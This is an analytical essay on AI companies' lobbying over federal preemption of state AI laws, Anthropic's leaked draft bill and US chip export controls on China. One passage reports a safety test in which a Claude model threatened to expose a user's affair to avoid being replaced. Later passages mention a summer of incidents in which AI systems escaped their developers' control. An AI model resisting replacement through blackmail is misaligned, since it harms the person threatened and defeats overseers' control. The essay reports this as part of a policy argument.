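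OpenAI and Anthropic have since returned to supporting stricter rules. OpenAI now supports compulsory testing and audits, but it still doesn't support letting the government block a release, as Anthropic now does. Google has consistently preferred lighter rules than Hassabis's warnings might suggest. xAI has taken too few positions on comparable laws to show whether it is moving toward stricter or lighter regulation. Of the four companies, OpenAI asked for the strictest rule in 2023, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic was asking for the strictest.

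## What did the companies want federal law to do to state AI laws?

By 2025 the American rules that most worried frontier developers came from state legislatures, and Congress had the power to override them. OpenAI and Google asked Congress to do so. Anthropic fought an override that would have left nothing in place of the state laws, but it was willing to give them up in exchange for a federal law. Its position on how strong that law had to be shifted between 2025 and 2026, and a draft bill that leaked in October 2026 was much weaker than what Anthropic had publicly demanded four months earlier.

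### Moratorium, ceiling and floor

Congress can preempt state laws by replacing them with national standards, which is how the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes preemption. Congress can also forbid states to regulate something and set no standard of its own.

A moratorium blocks state laws for a set period. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A federal ceiling sets a national rule and bars states from going beyond it. Nuclear safety works roughly this way, because under the Atomic Energy Act a federal commission regulates the radiation safety of reactors and states cannot add their own standards. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states be stricter. The minimum wage is an example, and many states set theirs far above the federal $7.25 an hour.

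Under a moratorium, the hypothetical company whose safety plan consists of a few dozen questions about biological weapons would not need a plan at all. Under a ceiling that required only transparency, it would have to publish the plan, but Massachusetts could not send in outside evaluators to report how poor it was. A floor with the same requirement would still allow Massachusetts to send them.

Supporters of preemption argue that innovation suffers when companies have to follow different rules in each state. A federal ceiling would solve that problem, whereas under a floor each state could still add its own duties. Weinberg disagrees in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, arguing that independent legislatures working in parallel come up with ideas that a single regulator never would. He wants Congress to set a floor for the risks it is best placed to handle, such as national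 security. His argument is strongest for a technology that lawmakers understand poorly, which is how Anthropic described AI when it asked California not to prescribe safety tests.

### OpenAI's request to the White House

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission, dated 13 March, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. It suggested that the Commerce Department run the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would share what they had learned and give officials access to their models where appropriate. In return they would get relief from state regulation, including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, and argued that complying with burdensome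 state laws would help China.

The count of 781 bills made the burden look heavier than it was. Legislators introduce many more bills than they pass, and most AI bills have little to do with frontier models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 six months earlier, and no state yet had a law in force on catastrophic risks from AI.

OpenAI had already told California in 2024 that the federal government should handle these risks. Its new proposal was closer to a moratorium on state laws than to a federal ceiling on them, because the federal part of the deal was voluntary. OpenAI repeated the request in its June 2026 plan, but this time it accepted mandatory federal testing in return.

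In the same 2025 consultation, Google similarly asked for a national framework that would override state rules on the development of frontier models.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

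The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to federal money. Ted Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of broadband funding, so states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors objected. Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, agreed to a five-year version of the ban with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

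Preemption had more support than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and many Republicans who voted with him still wanted a national rule.

Altman had told senators in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules, though he still asked for a light federal framework. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. Anthropic lobbied against the ban and seems to have been the only leading frontier developer that campaigned openly against it.

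### Amodei's essay in the New York Times

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, while senators were still negotiating. He accepted that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and could weaken America in its competition with China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He also argued that if Congress blocked the states without a plan of its own, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

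He gave an example from Anthropic's testing. Researchers had told a Claude model that a newer one would soon replace it and had given it access to a user's emails. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair to his wife unless he cancelled the replacement.

Instead of the moratorium, Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to write a national transparency standard. AI developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies and their plans for reducing risk, and say what they had done after the tests to make sure a model was safe. States could pass laws in the meantime, but he wanted these to be about transparency too and "not overly prescriptive or burdensome". The national standard could supersede them once it was adopted.

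Amodei opposed a moratorium on state AI laws but was open to a federal ceiling on how strict they could be, so he was not defending the states' right to regulate AI as they liked. In exchange for the ceiling, he was willing to accept a federal disclosure law, the kind of law he had told Newsom ten months earlier would not be enough.

A week after the essay appeared, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Amodei had left open whether his federal standard would replace only state transparency rules, which would have let New York keep the ban, or all state rules on frontier safety, which would have eliminated it.

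Supporters of preemption also criticised the essay. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, told the libertarian magazine Reason that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and might even make models harder to understand, though he favoured a national one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, thought Amodei had played down what states were planning, since the leading proposals included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. He said the real choice was between those state regimes and a "transparency-only federal floor". Chilson was in fact describing a ceiling, because a floor would let states keep their audits. Several of these proposals have sounded milder than they are because they were described as floors.

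### Two more attempts and an executive order

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which endorsed a more limited form of preemption. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. Anthropic replied that it would prefer a single national standard, but that if the federal government failed to act, it would keep opposing efforts to stop states from protecting their citizens.

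In November Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes. On the 20th, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the yearly defence bill, which Congress always passes. When Bullock (2025) discussed the attempt in *AI Federalism* a few days later, the wording was still unpublished, but he thought the late timing suggested something like the summer's moratorium. The attempt failed, as the moratorium had.

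The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order. A leaked copy, printed in *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*, dismissed California's SB 53 as based on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of that strategy in October in nearly the same words, so the drafters almost certainly had Anthropic in mind.

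Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump used it to create a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, have the Commerce Department list the laws it considered too onerous, threaten to withhold broadband money, and ask his advisers to write a preemption bill for Congress. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed a plan for the federal communications regulator to override state AI laws.

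xAI gave the task force its first victory. On 9 April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado from enforcing a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and on the same day Weiser agreed to pause enforcement. Three days after that the court blocked the law altogether, and Colorado's legislators began replacing it with a narrower one, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The law did not deal with catastrophic risk, so the case says little about whether xAI would accept state rules like those in SB 1047, which Musk had supported. But xAI had shown that a company could get rid of a state AI law without waiting for Congress.

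### The political committees

In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with the candidates. The network wanted a single national framework for AI instead of what its founders called a patchwork of state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave at least $25 million, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife Anna. One of the first politicians Leading the Future set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

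Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had funded groups to counter Leading the Future because the fight over preemption had put the company on the defensive.

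Anthropic's gift is better evidence of a company's position than the Brockmans' gift because it came from the company itself. The Brockmans gave their own money, so OpenAI could say that it was not a donor. Still, Greg Brockman helps run OpenAI, and he was paying to oppose the kind of state law that OpenAI wanted Congress to override. Anthropic's position was also politically risky because the White House was already hostile.

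### Anthropic's condition of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, the day Amodei called for binding tests, Anthropic also said Congress should not preempt state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Trump was pressing Congress at the time to override the state laws.

The framework Anthropic published that day was much more specific than Amodei's 2025 essay. Under the framework, the federal law would have to meet or exceed the strongest measures Anthropic proposed. Even then, it would displace state law only on the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and a company that complied with the federal law would get no immunity from lawsuits under state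 law.

Anthropic's proposal would override state AI laws only narrowly, and it set a stricter condition than Amodei had in 2025. He would have let a federal disclosure law supersede state rules, whereas Anthropic now wanted Congress to enact its whole framework before overriding them.

### What the leaked draft contained

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. This gave outsiders an unusual opportunity to compare a company's private requests with its public statements. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and told Politico that it represented the June framework, calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

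The fullest accounts of the bill's terms are *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the second by the editor of the newsletter Transformer. The table compares those terms with the framework.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
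| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators who meet published standards, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Choosing and paying evaluators | Ratings, random assignment and shared funding suggested | Developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
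| Who can block it | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Later changes | Agency reviews which developers are covered and may make rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws | Narrow override, only for a federal law as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

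On blocking, the draft combined the most cautious options on the framework's list. Anthropic had suggested in June that an agency might have to go to court, and it had taken its definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, from California law. The draft also required the risk to be imminent, which was a large addition. In the framework, imminence mattered only for emergency measures that a court could later reverse.

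The draft also favoured the developer in court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Judges would presumably consider that harm anyway, but listing only the harms of a blocking order encourages them to give those harms more weight.

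The draft departed furthest from the framework on evaluators. In June Anthropic had warned against "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will demand the least, and had suggested remedies. The draft included none of them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Suppose the company with the few dozen questions hires an evaluator known for quick work. The evaluator has certified itself, and the company pays it. The evaluator reports no imminent risk. If it had found one, it would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce officials are uneasy about the model, but they have no standard to hold the evaluator to and may know little about the model beyond what the evaluator has told them. To stop the release, they have to make their own case to a federal judge. California could not intervene,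 though today it could at least try to persuade one of its own courts.

Calvin said he was "viscerally angry" about the draft and thought it probably made a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, three laws that Anthropic counted among its achievements. It would presumably also have overridden the Massachusetts provision on outside evaluators, which Anthropic had praised that summer.

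### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill to compare with Anthropic's. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require model cards (public summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew the bill from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

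Bullock had called that longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed, mainly because of the power it gave regulators. It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, license auditors, withdraw licences, and set minimum requirements for audits. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, companies pay auditors who need no licence, and he expected competition among them to lower audit standards. Anthropic's draft had the same weakness, but it would apply nationally and no state could correct it.

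Bullock nevertheless thought Congress should not pass the longer draft as written, because for three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and nobody could predict how broadly courts would read that phrase. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced only state rules on those three subjects.

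Anthropic's draft came close to that exchange. Hashim found its treatment of state laws mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's, since both would displace state frontier safety laws but keep state rules on matters such as child safety. The main difference was a clause in Anthropic's draft that would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model. He also thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research.

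In one respect, Anthropic's draft was better than the Great American AI Act, though Anthropic's critics did not acknowledge it. Bullock had complained that the Act did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. Anthropic's draft contained an explicit procedure for taking a model off the market. The procedure was so demanding that it might never have worked in time, but Congress could have relaxed the requirements more easily than it could have created the power from scratch.

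Hashim thought the timing made Anthropic's draft worse. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, but Anthropic was circulating a weaker one afterwards. Once passed, Anthropic's draft would have been hard to strengthen, because that would have required another act of Congress. Congress was moving slowly. By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

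### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days, in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said a new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

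Cimino conceded less on court orders. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, so judges should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the procedure to the one federal officials can use when they go to court over an urgent workplace danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that the comparison weakened Cimino's argument. In workplace cases, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, even though the dangers are ordinary. With frontier AI, some mistakes may be irreversible, so he thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

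Anthropic had a recent reason to fear that arrangement. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing the company's model Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock noted that the company got no due process and that the legal basis was questionable. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after suffering from a capricious government.

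That explanation is plausible, but the draft was poorly designed for the purpose if Cimino described it correctly. Stanciuc reported that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it did not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls. On Cimino's reading, the government could have done the same thing to Anthropic again, and the new obstacles would mainly have protected developers from the orderly procedure that Anthropic was proposing.

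Amodei went further than Cimino in a December 2026 post replying to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, carries the whole post in translation. He took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the text was too broad on preemption. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill through Congress. For such an attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it, as he had with SB 1047.

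The admission makes it less likely that Amodei personally chose to weaken Anthropic's position. But before the criticism began, the company's spokesperson had endorsed the draft as something Congress should act on, so the admission does not show that Anthropic was only exploring ideas. It also means that Anthropic's lobbyists gave lawmakers a text that contradicted the company's published condition on state laws, and that Amodei found out what was wrong with the text after the leak.

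He defended the use of courts by arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to develop a disciplined procedure, and may end up approving models more leniently than one that has to justify its decisions to a judge. This is a sensible reason to make officials explain themselves in court, but it does not explain why the court should give no weight to their expertise, or why the bill should list only the harms of blocking models.

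### Was the position the same "since 2024"?

Cimino also claimed that Anthropic had been consistent. He wrote that since 2024 it had said Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be narrow. He cited no statement from 2024. In October 2024, Anthropic preferred a federal law and wanted state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow. That position is compatible with his account, but it didn't specify how strong the federal law would have to be.

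The record of 2025 contradicts Cimino more directly. Amodei's New York Times essay did set a test, but a transparency standard was enough to pass it. A national transparency law would not have been "very strong" by any measure Anthropic has used, before or since, though Cimino could fairly answer that it would have been stronger than anything it replaced, since no state had yet enacted one for frontier models. A month after the essay, in its reply to the AI Action Plan, Anthropic still opposed preemption only if the federal government failed to act. It did not demand audits or a power to block releases, conditions that first appear in June 2026.

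Anthropic consistently refused to give up state laws without getting something in return, unlike the Republicans behind the moratorium and OpenAI, which offered a voluntary partnership. Anthropic asked for more in return as it came to see AI as more dangerous. The leaked draft is the exception, because it would have let Congress override more state law than the framework allowed, in return for a weaker federal law.

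Amodei changed his position again in December, writing that Anthropic would support federal rules that worked mainly as a floor, not a ceiling. In June, the company had been willing to let a strong federal law displace state rules on testing and evaluators. He added that Anthropic would support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills fitted its principles. By that standard, it should ask for changes to the FRONTIER Act, which would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

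## Did the companies change their minds about selling AI chips to China?

Anthropic did not change its mind. It has wanted to keep advanced chips from China since 2023. At first it made general remarks about the supply chain, but it later named the Nvidia products it wanted banned, and it kept asking for restrictions after President Trump began allowing more sales. OpenAI also supported controls in early 2025, though it put more weight on spreading American AI abroad. That August, Altman said he doubted that controls worked.

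### How the controls work

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China AI chips above a set performance limit. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has responded by making weaker versions that fall just under the limit, and officials have then tightened it. The controls of October 2022 barred Nvidia's H100 but allowed a cut-down version called the H800. A year later the Biden administration banned the H800 as well. That left the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them.

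Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and China cannot legally buy them. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that this equipment gives America its most durable leverage. China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but it would struggle to copy a whole production line.

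American policy on chip exports changed several times in 2025. In January the departing Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which extended export licensing to most of the world, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security. The administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited the White House, according to Windows Central. In December Trump approved sales to China of the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could still not be sold there.

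### The Wall Street Journal essay

Amodei had been vague about chips before the Senate in 2023. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, he called for strong export controls in the Wall Street Journal, writing with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. They argued that the incoming administration could give America and its allies a historic advantage, but that it would need strong controls to do so. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, made less capable chips than Nvidia, and they thought it was struggling to supply even its home market.

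### The DeepSeek essay

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. This seemed to mean that controls had failed or that chips mattered less than people had thought. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made the controls more important.

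He began with scaling, the tendency of models to get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

Costs also keep falling as researchers find more efficient methods. An improvement that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach the 40 percent level for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guessed that such gains together cut the cost of a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. But developers still spend as much as before, or more, to train better models, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

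Greater efficiency therefore makes each chip more valuable. If costs fall to a quarter in a year, 10,000 chips can do the work that 40,000 did the year before, and a country that cannot buy those 10,000 chips loses four times as much work as it would have a year earlier.

Amodei used the same trend to explain DeepSeek's low costs. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by the time of V3. He judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a factor of about two, so it would have been normal for it to cost an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $40 million, a model on this trend would cost $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure, which covered only the training of one model. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion,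 and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many.

R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, to V3. The technique was new enough that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly produce good reasoning models. Amodei expected this period to end once companies spent hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the second stage.

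He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. In his view, American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might gain the upper hand by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and America and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

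Amodei thought that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He also wanted the government to ban the H20.

Amodei's account of costs is persuasive, but it implies that export controls can preserve a lead without permanently keeping a dangerous ability out of China. If costs fall fourfold a year and Chinese developers get the same improvements, a country with a tenth of America's computing power reaches any given level of ability about twenty months later. Amodei conceded that a unipolar world might not last, and he said only that AI might extend the lead.

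Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by two to three months in 2026, down from 12 to 14, while America was mostly tightening its export controls. In a paper that May, Anthropic attributed China's progress partly to its researchers' talent, but also to loopholes in the controls and to "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for assuming that the contest would be decided within two years, much as Amodei had in January 2025.

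The narrow gap is stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast than against his policy, because America never applied the controls he wanted. The H20 went back on sale, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached overseas data centres that Chinese companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

### The diffusion rule and Nvidia's rebuttal

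In February 2025 Amodei called the diffusion rule a "less immediate concern", Semafor reported. Anthropic's submission to the White House the next month asked for tighter controls and singled out the H20 but did not cite the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). By 29 April, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the company "strongly supports" the rule and called it essential to winning the competition with China. The government had just banned the H20, so smuggling through third countries had become the more urgent problem.

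The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explains. Close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most other countries fell in between. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit, because a smuggler could make several purchases just below the existing one. But it also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments.

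To show that the controls were working, Anthropic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates the gap grows by two-thirds every year. Anthropic also argued, on grounds unrelated to safety, that the rule would ensure that American firms built the coming data centres in America.

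Anthropic illustrated the smuggling problem with stories of people hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps or packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

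The National (2025) traced the anecdotes to a story from 2022, the year the broad controls began, so they are weak evidence about smuggling in 2025. But when Nvidia mocked them, it did not answer Anthropic's more serious point that documented cases involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Huang made a better argument when he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that if the rule forced Nvidia out of foreign markets, Huawei would take its place. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes an old debate between a camp that wants to restrict American technology and one that, like Huang, wants to "flood the zone" with it until it becomes the world standard. Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. If so, Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon, but Nvidia's absence could still give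 Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to improve.

According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called it an "open question" whether the chip export controls were wise, but thought America should keep them because it had already done the damage of alerting China to the importance of chips.

### Giving up Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it would no longer serve any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another excluded region, wherever the business operated.

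Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the block as the first such limit by an American AI company. It reported that an Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times the block would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Chhabra later told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit.

The figure is Anthropic's own. Anthropic said Chinese-owned customers could use distillation to build competing models, so the ban protected its product as well as costing it sales. Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would stop OpenAI or Google from picking up the customers Anthropic had refused.

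### "Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

In the same testimony, on 2 December, Chhabra urged the government not to allow sales of the H200. He said future generations would see looser controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Trump approved the sales later that month.

Amodei was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison conveys how dangerous he thinks powerful AI could be, but it doesn't fit his earlier DeepSeek essay. He wrote there that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and nuclear weapons offer North Korea no comparable benefits.

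Brookings published a defense of Trump's decision, arguing that unless superintelligence is close, strict controls needlessly cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. The argument relied on evidence that AI progress had plateaued, but rapid advances in 2026 have since contradicted that evidence.

### OpenAI, the Gulf and Altman's doubts

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI also supported chip controls, but as part of a plan to win foreign markets. It proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers, continuing to shut out China, and moving more countries into the top tier if they committed to using AI in line with democratic principles.

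Two months later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. The diffusion rule had put the United Arab Emirates in the middle tier, where chip imports were capped, so OpenAI had a direct interest in looser rules for such countries. Anthropic, which decided that summer to seek investment from the Gulf, had no comparable project there.

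On 14 August, Altman told reporters in San Francisco that he was worried about China and that America was underestimating it (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). Asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer chips reached China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work" (Newsio, 2025). He thought the government might control the wrong thing, or that people might build chip factories or find other workarounds.

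Altman doubted that export controls worked but did not ask the government to lift them, so his remarks were a clear departure from OpenAI's March submission but not a reversal. Controls on chipmaking machines partly address his point about factories, since Chhabra told the Senate that China was struggling to make advanced chips in large numbers without ASML's best equipment. They do not address workarounds such as renting computing power abroad, which Chinese companies were already doing.

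### What changed in Anthropic's position

Anthropic kept its position on selling AI chips to China and emphasized it more over time. In 2023 Amodei already wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries, and every later request went in the same direction. He asked for a ban on H20 sales when they were legal, welcomed the ban when it was imposed, and opposed H200 sales when the president wanted them. Anthropic asked for more restrictions on chips, even though it asked for less domestic regulation when politicians became less willing to act.

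Amodei's reasons changed more than his requests did. In 2023 he argued that keeping the technology from adversaries would leave room for strict rules at home. In the DeepSeek essay he did not mention standards for American companies, and his goal was now to keep democracies ahead and prevent China from gaining military dominance.

Anthropic also adapted its language to the new government. Its April 2025 comment defended a rule written under Biden by repeatedly praising the export controls of "the first Trump Administration", and Chhabra criticised Biden for not acting decisively enough.

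### Do controls protect Anthropic from competition?

Other critics joined Nvidia in attributing Amodei's position to self-interest. In September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily published the same charge in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Amodei might be trying to shield Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya also questioned whether safety was Amodei's real motive.

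The accusation from Nvidia and Chinese state media is reasonable, even though Nvidia wanted to sell chips and the state media speak for the government that the controls target. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, that ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Fewer chips for Chinese developers would mean weaker competitors for Anthropic, and could leave more chips for American buyers while supplies are short.

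Anthropic's defenders can point out that its position put it at odds with Nvidia, a major supplier and investor. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes. Two months later, Amodei compared Nvidia's chip sales to China to arming North Korea, which is good evidence that Nvidia did not dictate his views on chips.

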